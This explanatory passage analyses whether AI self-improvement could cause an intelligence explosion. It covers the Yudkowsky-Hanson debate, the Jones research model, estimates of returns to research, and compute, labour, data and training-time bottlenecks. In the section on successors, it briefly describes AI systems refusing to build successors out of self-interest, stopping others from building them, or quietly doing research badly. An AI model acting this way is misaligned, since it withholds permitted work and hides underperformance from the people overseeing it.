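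Yudkowsky argued from the history of life that an AI that redesigned itself would be something new. Natural selection produced better and better animals but hardly changed as a process, and human brains then produced better and better technology while staying much the same themselves. A self-redesigning AI would be the first of these processes to keep getting better at making improvements. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At a constant speed, the distance covered grows steadily, but if the speed were proportional to the distance already covered, the distance would grow exponentially. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI's progress to be either flat or explosive, depending on whether the AI was above a certain threshold.

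Hanson tested this against the past. If changes to the improver matter most, the great accelerations in human history should follow changes in how people think. But the arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, and Hanson doubted that writing caused farming or that scientific thinking caused industry. Farming came from gradually accumulated knowledge about plants and animals, and industry perhaps from networks of specialists. Yudkowsky replied that farming had not even come to mind as a major innovation, and that it mattered mainly because it fed many more brains. Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change to the improver will speed up growth if past ones did not. Some months later, Yudkowsky argued that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. Hanson also argued that a system may be able to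 rewrite itself without knowing how to do it well, and the experiments on self-improving agents bear this out.

In the debate, Hanson guessed that an economy of machine minds might double in size every week to month. The growth would come from many firms buying and selling improvements, with no single machine contributing more than a small part. Hanson later wrote, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that the lone self-improving machine looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot".

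Much of the disagreement is about whether improvements spread between AI projects. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives an example of each possibility. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could easily import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees gained nothing from the genetic changes that made human ancestors cleverer, so they fell further behind. AI projects that can copy one another's improvements will advance together, but if improvements stay secret or work in only one system, a seven-day lead could become impossible to close. Yudkowsky leans towards a local explosion, mainly because he expects very large returns. But he also concedes that chess programs improved faster once developers shared their code, and that Hanson's argument had made a global process more plausible.

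The evidence up to late 2026 is closer to Hanson's picture. A harness evolved for one model also improved the results of another, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had almost equal scores on Epoch's index. But people still directed the work during this period, and companies keep many of their methods secret. Hanson also objects mainly to the idea of one machine pulling ahead of everyone else. A worldwide network of AI systems could still go from AI+ to AI++, and as Yudkowsky points out, improvements that spread easily between machines would not spread to human brains.

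### Whether a machine would want a successor

Machines might be able to build better machines and still not do it. Good recalls a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable.

That solves the problem only if the changed machine has the same goal as the original. A machine with a goal has a reason not to create a successor with a different one, and the same reason applies to thoroughly rewriting itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine avoids this difficulty in theory because it accepts only rewrites that it can prove will serve its existing goal. Systems that improve by trial and error have no such guarantee, so they would face the same alignment problem that their makers faced.

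Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion. AI+ systems might decline to build successors because people designed them that way, or because they were intelligent enough to see that building successors was against their interests. They might also be able to stop others from building them. One reply is that a single AI+ that greatly valued creating more intelligent AI would be enough for an explosion. Chalmers thinks this may be correct if that system comes first, but that otherwise existing AI+ systems might keep it under control.

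For now, people at AI companies decide whether to train the next model, and the companies compete to do it first. A model that was reluctant to help would slow them down only if it could refuse and no other model would do the work, or if it could do the work badly without their noticing.

### Fizzle, combustion or explosion

Yudkowsky treats the central issue as one of returns on investment, meaning how much AI systems gain when they put their improved abilities into further improvement. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to through fission. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's team slowly pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod until *k* reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons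 began to double every two minutes. The growth was that slow only because it depended on a small share of neutrons that appeared after a delay. If *k* had been 1.0006 without them, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

With a *k* below 1, AI self-improvement would fizzle out, which could happen if each equal gain in performance took exponentially more computing power. A *k* slightly above 1 would mean something like ordinary economic growth at a faster rate. Yudkowsky calls this combustion and roughly identifies it with Hanson's view. An explosion would need a *k* well above 1 and a short delay, as when an AI can improve its own software without waiting for a new chip factory.

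Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have required exponentially more natural selection. Yudkowsky admits that the comparison is heavily oversimplified. It is also indirect, since improvements that evolved easily may still be hard to engineer.

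Fermi had calculated beforehand that the reaction could sustain itself once the pile was between 56 and 57 layers high. Nobody understands AI well enough to make that kind of calculation. The classical argument establishes that an intelligence explosion is possible and would follow if the returns were high enough for enough generations, but finding out whether they are requires measurement.

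## Returns to research effort and the condition for acceleration

The quantity to measure is the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses a toy example to explain why *r* matters.

Suppose a fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Ideas then get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers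 finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. The pace stays constant when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before, so progress accelerates only if each takes fewer than that.

### The Jones model

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research improves technology. Applied to AI software, it reads

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* × *R*^λ × *A*^(1 − β).

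Here *A* is the efficiency of the software, d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it improves, *R* is the research effort going in at that moment, and *θ* is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* × *R*^λ / *A*^β.

More research effort raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up as the number of researchers grows. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52%, and multiplying it by ten makes progress about four times as fast. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis that found fairly strong losses of this kind.

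The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the same researchers achieve a 29% lower growth rate after each doubling of efficiency. If β were zero, ideas would never get harder to find, and if it were negative, each discovery would make the next one easier.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Bloom and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that β is positive. Assuming λ = 1, they estimate β at about 3.1 for the productivity of the whole US economy. At that value, each time productivity doubles, keeping it growing at the same rate takes about 8.6 times as much research.

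Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data and found that the 67 yearly figures from 1948 to 2014 were only about as informative as three independent ones for telling λ and β apart, because research effort and productivity rose so closely together. The data could not even rule out λ = 0, which would mean that research had no effect on productivity. Few people would believe that, but the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside the data.

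Even if ideas get harder to find, *r* can be well above 1. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, research effort must have grown about eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings, to make up for the fall in productivity. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times in the same period, so *r* was roughly 5. Davidson's earlier estimates, which Forethought cites, are similar, at about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for the graphics chips used to train AI. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an *r* of only about 0.3.

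### When AI does the research

With a fixed number of human researchers, a positive β means that growth slows as software improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^λ / *A*^β, or *A*^(λ − β). Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that

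*r* = λ/β > 1.

After efficiency doubles, research effort must rise to 2^(1/*r*) times its previous level to keep growth steady. The doubling also supplies twice as many AI researchers, so progress accelerates if the required increase is less than twofold and slows if it is more. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* is 1.2 and effort must rise 1.78-fold, so progress accelerates. If β is 0.75 instead, *r* is 0.8 and effort must rise 2.38-fold, so progress slows.

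Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows both cases, starting when AI takes over all the research and assuming the first doubling takes a month.

| | *r* = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | *r* = 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling relative to the last | 0.933 | 1.11 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 0.54 months | 2.5 months |
| Time to become about 1,000 times as efficient | 7.5 months | 16.7 months |
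| Gain in efficiency after a year | about 12 million times | about 270 times |

At *r* = 1.2, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 13 months, and the equation gives infinite efficiency just before month 15. At *r* = 0.8 there is no self-sustaining acceleration, but a 270-fold gain in a year would still be much faster than any so far. If the first doubling took six months, every time in the table would be six times as long.

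*r* determines whether progress speeds up, but not how sharply. If λ were 1 and β were 0.83, *r* would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 89% as long as the last. Progress would become ten times as fast after about eight months and only a millionfold gain in efficiency. Forethought assumes λ = 1 when it calculates doubling times, so for *r* = 3 it finds that each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6, each would take 76% as long.

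The weakest step in the derivation is the one from efficiency to research effort. It assumes that no task needs a person and that a shortage of chips for experiments never slows the AI researchers. It also treats the quantity of researchers as a substitute for their quality. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that such a model implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

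Forethought converts gains in ability into equivalent gains in efficiency. A smarter model counts as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies would. This keeps the equation simple but makes *A* much harder to measure, since no benchmark shows how many ordinary researchers would match the output of a better one.

### Ceilings on efficiency

At *r* = 1.2 and λ = 0.6, software must become ten billion times as efficient before progress is ten times as fast. That would take about 25 years at the pace of the 700-fold gain since GPT-2, if so large a gain is possible.

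A fixed amount of hardware can do only so much, so software efficiency must have a ceiling. Suppose it is 1,000 times the efficiency of the first AI that can do all the research. Even if *r* stayed at 1.2 until then, progress would only become twice as fast before it stopped. The software would reach the ceiling in seven and a half months, compared with nearly seventeen at *r* = 0.8. With a ceiling this low, an *r* slightly above 1 would never produce the runaway growth that the equation predicts.

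Forethought expects *r* to fall gradually as software approaches its limit, rather than stay constant and then suddenly drop. At the limit, *r* would be zero because more research would bring no further progress. The acceleration would end earlier, when *r* fell below 1. So if AI takes over research sooner, while software is further from its limit, *r* is more likely to be above 1 at that point.

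Nobody knows the upper limit of intelligence. Forethought, like Chalmers, sees no good reason to expect it just above the human level, since humans are probably only the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. Forethought also expects developers to train human-level AI with orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain uses in growing to adulthood. If so, the brain shows that an AI could learn far more efficiently.

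This is a reasonable argument for large gains, but it doesn't establish a factor of ten billion. It also concerns the compute needed for learning, while the number of AI researchers that a set of chips can run depends on the compute needed to run a trained model. However, a minimum amount of compute for running a human-level researcher would not limit how good a researcher the chips can run. If *A* includes better ideas, its ceiling could be much higher than if it measured only savings in compute.

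Individual parts of the software have lower limits on improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that AlphaEvolve improved at Google. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its efficiency can at most double. A part that stops improving also limits the gains from improving the rest. If two processes each take half of the computing time and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency would only double even if that process came to take no time at all. AI could then cause what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while and stalls once the parts that AI can improve take up little of the computing time.

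### Estimates from past software

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does all the research, using the results of human effort. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the simplest estimate of *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. For the US economy as a whole, productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15%, so the same calculation gives 0.27, close to the 0.32 implied by the work of Bloom and colleagues.

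The shortcut can badly misestimate *r* when growth is not steady. If a team of constant size made its program 10% better in a year, the shortcut would give an infinite *r* because research effort did not grow, even though the program may just be new and still have many easy improvements left.

Erdil and colleagues checked the shortcut on Stockfish, an open-source chess program with detailed records. They measured its efficiency from its playing strength, using the known effect of extra computing time on that strength. They measured research effort by the number of test games that volunteers' computers ran each day to try out changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut gives an *r* of 2.4. A full statistical fit of the Jones equation gave 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a true value at the threshold.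 The estimate also concerns returns to running more tests, which may differ from returns to having more researchers think of things to test.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the total improvement over a long period, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in each one. One figure can't determine both λ and β, so they began with a very wide range of possible values and gave more weight to those that would have produced the observed improvement.

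| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of practice needed) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

All four central estimates are above 1, but the evidence behind them is thin. For the highest, for SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with the claim, in one sentence of another paper's abstract, that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware. The estimate for computer vision is almost the same as the 1.45 given by the shortcut. In chess, where they had enough data to check the shortcut, its result was nearly three times too high.

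Forethought gives the most weight to computer vision because it is the closest of these fields to frontier AI. Forethought also roughly estimates *r* for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, so *r* would be around 4. Eth and Davidson warn readers to take this figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

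They then adjust for what such data leave out. Gains from better training methods multiply with gains from better harnesses and from techniques that make a model run faster, which might raise *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities that efficiency figures miss might raise it by another factor of two. With both adjustments, their best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4. Both factors are judgments rather than measurements. Without them, the evidence closest to AI would put *r* only moderately above 1, with a range that extends below 1.

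Newer estimates use data on language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025) argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise. Tadepalli lists their central estimates as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09).

Tadepalli's own estimate is lower, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It relies mainly on how fast the computation needed to run a model at a given performance level has fallen. Running efficiency is more relevant to the argument than training efficiency because it determines how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. But the data come from few models over a short period, so Tadepalli combines them with three estimates based on training.

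Most of the uncertainty in this estimate comes from how fast efficiency is growing. With staff at AI companies growing 2.5-fold a year, *r* is 0.4 if efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year and 2.5 if it grows tenfold. Published estimates of efficiency growth cover that range. The value of *r* also depends on how research effort is measured. With efficiency growing threefold a year, *r* is 1.6 if effort doubles each year but only 1.0 if it triples. Erdil and colleagues point out that in a young field, the staff of a few leading projects can grow much faster than the field as a whole, and it is often unclear which to count.

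### When compute and researchers grow together

A more serious problem is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers in all the AI data. Researchers use computing power to test ideas, so some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from more and larger experiments. An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would have to happen without that growth in computing power.

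As a rough illustration, suppose that software efficiency triples each year while staff grow 2.5-fold and chips 3.3-fold. If staff are the only input, *r* is 1.2. If people and chips contribute equally to research effort, so that doubling just one of them raises effort by 41%, then effort has grown faster than staff numbers and *r* falls to 1.04. When AI takes over the research and the number of chips stays fixed, only the half of research effort that people used to supply grows with software efficiency. The value of *r* to compare with the threshold is then 0.52, so progress slows down. The equal split is only an assumption, but the same historical record can support either acceleration or a fizzle, depending on the relative contributions of people and chips, which cannot be determined from that record.

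Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. If the number of useful experiments grew in proportion to efficiency, *r* in this example would go back up to 1.04. Whether the number would grow that much depends on how much of what they need to know researchers can learn from small experiments.

Fixed hardware could also make β larger. In the past, each increase in computing power let researchers look for methods that work only at the new scale, where the easiest ones had not yet been found. Without further increases, they would have to keep searching at a scale where they have already found the easiest improvements. Gundlach and colleagues found that efficiency improved faster at frontier scale than at small scale, which is consistent with this worry.

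Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for *r* from about 1–4 to about 0.5–2 to allow for fixed hardware. They still consider a software-driven explosion "at least decently likely" if AI automates the research and people do not prevent it. However, the new range runs from half the threshold of 1 to twice it, so it is a reason to take an explosion seriously but gives little reason to expect one rather than for progress to slow down.

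More years of the same kind of data would not help much, because when two inputs grow at steady rates, a longer record shows only their combined effect. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because money and talent tend to go to fields that already look promising. Erdil and colleagues looked for an outside influence on research effort that would let them isolate the effect of research effort on chess software, but did not find a suitable one.

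Ho and Whitfill therefore argue that experiments are now the best way to get better evidence. A company could, for example, give similar research teams different amounts of computing power and compare how much each improved the same training method. It could also keep computing power fixed and vary the number of researchers, human or AI. A few months of experiments would provide little evidence about how β changes over many doublings, but they could show how much progress depends on researchers rather than computing power.

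## Bottlenecks: compute, human work, data and training time

Full automation would make researchers plentiful but leave chips for experiments, human judgment, data and time as scarce as before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI reaches expert level at research, one frontier company's current computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. How much faster progress became would depend on whether the extra thinking could make up for the other shortages.

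### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if it can't. A bakery can replace gas with electricity, but it can't replace flour with more bakers. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere in between, and economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per employee. If σ is zero, the company needs the two in fixed proportions and keeps the same ratio.

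The dividing line is σ = 1. At or above it, a company with fixed compute can increase its research effort without limit by adding researchers. Below it there is a ceiling. In the standard formula, with compute *K* and researchers *L* equally important and both set to 1 at the start,

effort = [½ *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

When σ is below 1, the inner exponents are negative, so the term with *L* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. If *K* stays at 1, effort cannot exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

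| σ | Highest possible research effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times the starting level |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts the usual estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, at about 0.45 to 0.87 in other parts of the economy. If labor and compute had a similar elasticity in AI research, even unlimited AI researchers could make progress only about 2 to 100 times as fast with a fixed amount of compute.

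A ceiling on effort also rules out lasting acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after effort stops growing. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with σ below 1 and fixed compute, a software explosion is possible only if each discovery makes the next one easier, in which case a fixed team of human researchers would have been enough to cause one. With σ above 1, the condition is the usual *r* > 1.

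### Compute for experiments

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the cost of renting chips and the compute used for training. They then looked at how the companies' research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

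The result depends on what counts as an input. When Whitfill and Wu used total research compute, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes. When they instead used the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

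These opposite answers come from the same spending. The companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as the price of a given amount of computation fell steeply relative to wages. Buyers who shift their spending towards the input that has become cheaper are treating the inputs as substitutes. But the largest models grew so fast that one experiment at near-frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. By that measure, the companies spent a growing share on an input whose price had risen, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

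The data are not enough to settle which view is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had been constant. If it changed, Whitfill and Wu warn that their near-frontier estimate could be badly wrong, because their assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments fixed. Their other estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

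More efficient algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they improve the largest training run as much as the experiments. Forethought doubts that researchers need experiments of that size. Over the past decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments each year, yet algorithms kept improving. A huge AI workforce could also get more out of each experiment by choosing ideas more carefully, designing better tests and stopping unpromising runs early. If AI kept improving at predicting large-scale results from small tests, the number of useful experiments would grow even with a fixed supply of chips.

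Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is less confident about small tests. Multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory, looked unimpressive in 2019 because developers tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. It became important only as models grew. Josephson's team tested a small language model with three techniques that work at any scale, and the combined gain was equivalent to using 3.5 times as much training compute. The transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, gives a gain equivalent to 10 to 50 times as much compute, but only at large scale. Josephson estimates that perhaps 99% of past gains depended on scale, though this is a rough figure based on a literature survey and tests of one small model.

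Josephson suspects that small experiments have been enough so far because they have grown, and now use dozens or hundreds of top chips at the leading companies. On fixed hardware, that growth would stop. Forethought accepts that if algorithms would have improved only half as fast without growth in training compute, *r* is half the usual estimate, which could "very plausibly" block an explosion. More hopefully, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found so many methods that need scale because they expected training runs to keep growing and looked for methods to suit them. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that don't need scale, but nobody knows how many exist.

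In its 2025 note on compute, Forethought estimates that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, limited compute would do little to slow progress until the research workforce had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought bases the range mainly on its judgment, informed by talks with AI researchers, that unlimited AI labour would make progress at least 30 times as fast. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

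### Work that only people can do

Human work becomes the scarce input if AI can do most research tasks but not all of them. Tadepalli models this case with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed supply of chips for running AI. The model separates progress in capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, which is how much work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency.

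Here σ measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little on another. Nobody has measured this, so Tadepalli borrows the value 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation across the economy. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks, and efficiency is so high that AI labour is in effect unlimited. Research output is then at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers would produce on their own. With σ = 0.61, the exponent is 1/0.39, or about 2.56. If AI can do half the tasks, the ceiling is 2^2.56, or about 6 times the output. At 90% of tasks it is 10^2.56, or about 370 times.

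Part of this gain comes from people moving to the tasks AI can't do. When AI takes over half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the others, which is enough to double output. The rest comes because abundant AI work on some tasks partly makes up for scarce human work on others. Without this substitution (σ = 0), the ceilings would be only 2 and 10.

Efficiency alone therefore can't keep progress accelerating, because the tasks left to people come to set the pace. Capability alone fails for a different reason. If AI learns to do more tasks but needs as much compute for each as before, the same chips have to cover more work, and the AI workforce never grows. An explosion needs both

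λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

As in the Jones model, λ measures the benefit of more research effort and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. For every 1% improvement in the underlying technology, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks left to people shrinks by μ%. The left-hand ratio, the returns on efficiency, is *r* applied to the cost of running AI. The right-hand ratio, the returns on capability, is the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Whether progress speeds up in the long run depends on the smaller of the two ratios.

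AI never does every task in this model, so an explosion depends on how quickly the share of work left to people shrinks. Tadepalli estimates that rate from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. At these rates, software progress alone would cut the human share by more than two thirds a year.

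The returns on capability come to 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), well above the threshold of 1, while the returns on efficiency, at 1.07, are barely above it. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability fell short in 7%, and both fell short in 7%. Tadepalli does not treat the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

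Knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether a simulation ends in an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

The high returns on capability are less certain than their distance from the threshold suggests. The 60% figure relies on just 15 timed tasks that took people more than four hours. The model also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, but some short research tasks need good judgment, such as deciding when to abandon an idea, and people might keep doing these however long the horizon becomes. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out compute for experiments. If that compute is a serious bottleneck, an explosion is less likely than the simulations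 imply.

### Data

Chan and colleagues project that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Developers already rely more on having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research, where an agent can change code, run it and see the result, better than biology, where the agent may have to wait for laboratory results.

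Forethought does not expect the quantity of data to limit an intelligence explosion, because better software can reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can use the same data in every experiment. Data quality is a harder problem. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for its AI to learn from. Once AI surpasses the experts, it will have to make better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer.

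New methods bring another difficulty, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. A technique an AI had just invented would have no such literature, and current models need many examples to learn something well. AI could therefore match human researchers on existing methods but fall behind when working with techniques it has just invented.

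Forethought argues that both problems would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Steps that were getting shorter would keep getting shorter even if each took 50% longer. This holds only if the slowdown stays roughly constant. If each advance beyond human level made the next batch of training data disproportionately harder to produce, the difficulty of finding new ideas would in effect rise faster, and *r* could fall below 1. Forethought gives no measurements to rule this out. It also thinks that better data may account for much of the measured progress in algorithms. If people supplied that data and AI can't easily replace them, past estimates of *r* overstate its value during an intelligence explosion.

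### The time a training run takes

A new model can't help with research until its training is finished, and a large training run can take three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) represents this as a delay, τ, between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. The most important quantity in the model is a reproduction number, which is the boost to research from a small improvement in AI, divided by how much harder that improvement makes further progress. It works like *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor and has the same threshold of 1.

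The delay does not appear in the reproduction number, so it can't turn an explosion into a fizzle. But it does limit the speed. However much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can grow at a rate of at most

ln(reproduction number)/τ.

With a reproduction number of 1.5, the effect takes at least ten months to double if the delay is six months, but it could double in less than two months if the delay is one month. Delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor in the same way.

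A bottleneck that delays work has a different effect from one that keeps it from being used at all. Burtsev's reproduction number counts only the share of AI's potential contribution that gets through testing and into the next model. If overloaded human reviewers discard good ideas, that share falls, and the number may drop below 1.

Developers can also shorten training runs as their methods improve. Doubling training efficiency lets them train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a central estimate that software must double five times before progress becomes twice as fast. If developers use a sixth doubling to halve the training run, the whole cycle becomes twice as fast, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

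Retraining delays growth more if AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one of Forethought's simulations, growth became infinite after 5 months without retraining, 10 months with training runs that initially took 30 days, and 16 months with runs that initially took 100 days. These simulations leave out improvements to finished models, such as better tools or further training, which could reach the AIs doing the research much sooner.

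### Growth spurts

AI may also help much more with some parts of model development than with others, which is what causes the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. If developing a model takes two processes and their compute costs add up, overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiencies of the two processes:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Suppose that AI can improve only the second process, which uses 90% of the compute at first, and that it doubles that process's efficiency every month.

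| Month | Overall efficiency | Gain during the month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times the original | 82% |
| 2 | 3.1 times | 69% |
| 4 | 6.4 times | 36% |
| 6 | 8.8 times | 12% |
| 8 | 9.7 times | 3% |

Overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold, because the untouched process still uses a tenth of the original compute. Even if AI improved its own part faster and faster, progress would only reach this limit sooner. Somebody who saw only the first two months might mistake them for the start of an explosion.

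Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as reducing the cost of running a finished model. Speeding up kernels, as AlphaEvolve did, is also work of this kind. AI may help less with new model designs, which are expensive to test. A rapid fall in running costs would therefore be weak evidence of an explosion unless the harder parts of development were speeding up too. A stall might not be permanent, since AI might later learn to improve the rest of the process. Burtsev adds that a new research paradigm could allow another burst of progress.

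### What would prevent an explosion

On fixed hardware, a shortage of compute for experiments is the bottleneck most likely to prevent an explosion. It would do so if progress requires large experiments and better research can't reduce the number needed. More chips would ease the shortage, but only as fast as companies could build them. The need for human work could also prevent an explosion if AI took over the remaining tasks too slowly, or if people couldn't check and use what it produced. Training time would only delay an explosion. A shortage of data would probably also only delay it, unless good training data became ever harder to make.

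A long delay could still matter, because an acceleration that takes many years does not compress years of progress into months. A ceiling on the speed of progress might be too high to prevent such compression. With σ at 0.83, a shortage of compute would eventually end the acceleration, but progress could first become almost 32 times as fast, or more than two and a half years of progress per month.

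## How much AI now speeds up AI research

In 2026 AI companies began to publish figures on how much their own models speed up their research. Even the figures from a single company vary widely, because they measure different things. Here are four for Anthropic:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Staff's informal estimates of how much faster AI makes them (October 2026) | about 12 times |
| Code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 (second quarter of 2026) | 8 times |
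| Research staff's estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI (March 2026) | about 4 times |
| Pace at which the models improve, compared with before October 2025 (October 2026) | about twice |

The last figure matters most for recursive self-improvement because it is the only one that concerns the results of research rather than the work that goes into it. A large speedup in one kind of work can speed up the results much less. An engineer who spends half the day on code and does that part eight times as fast finishes the whole day's work only 1.8 times as fast, and the company gains even less if the finished code then has to wait for chips.

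### METR's assessment of Anthropic

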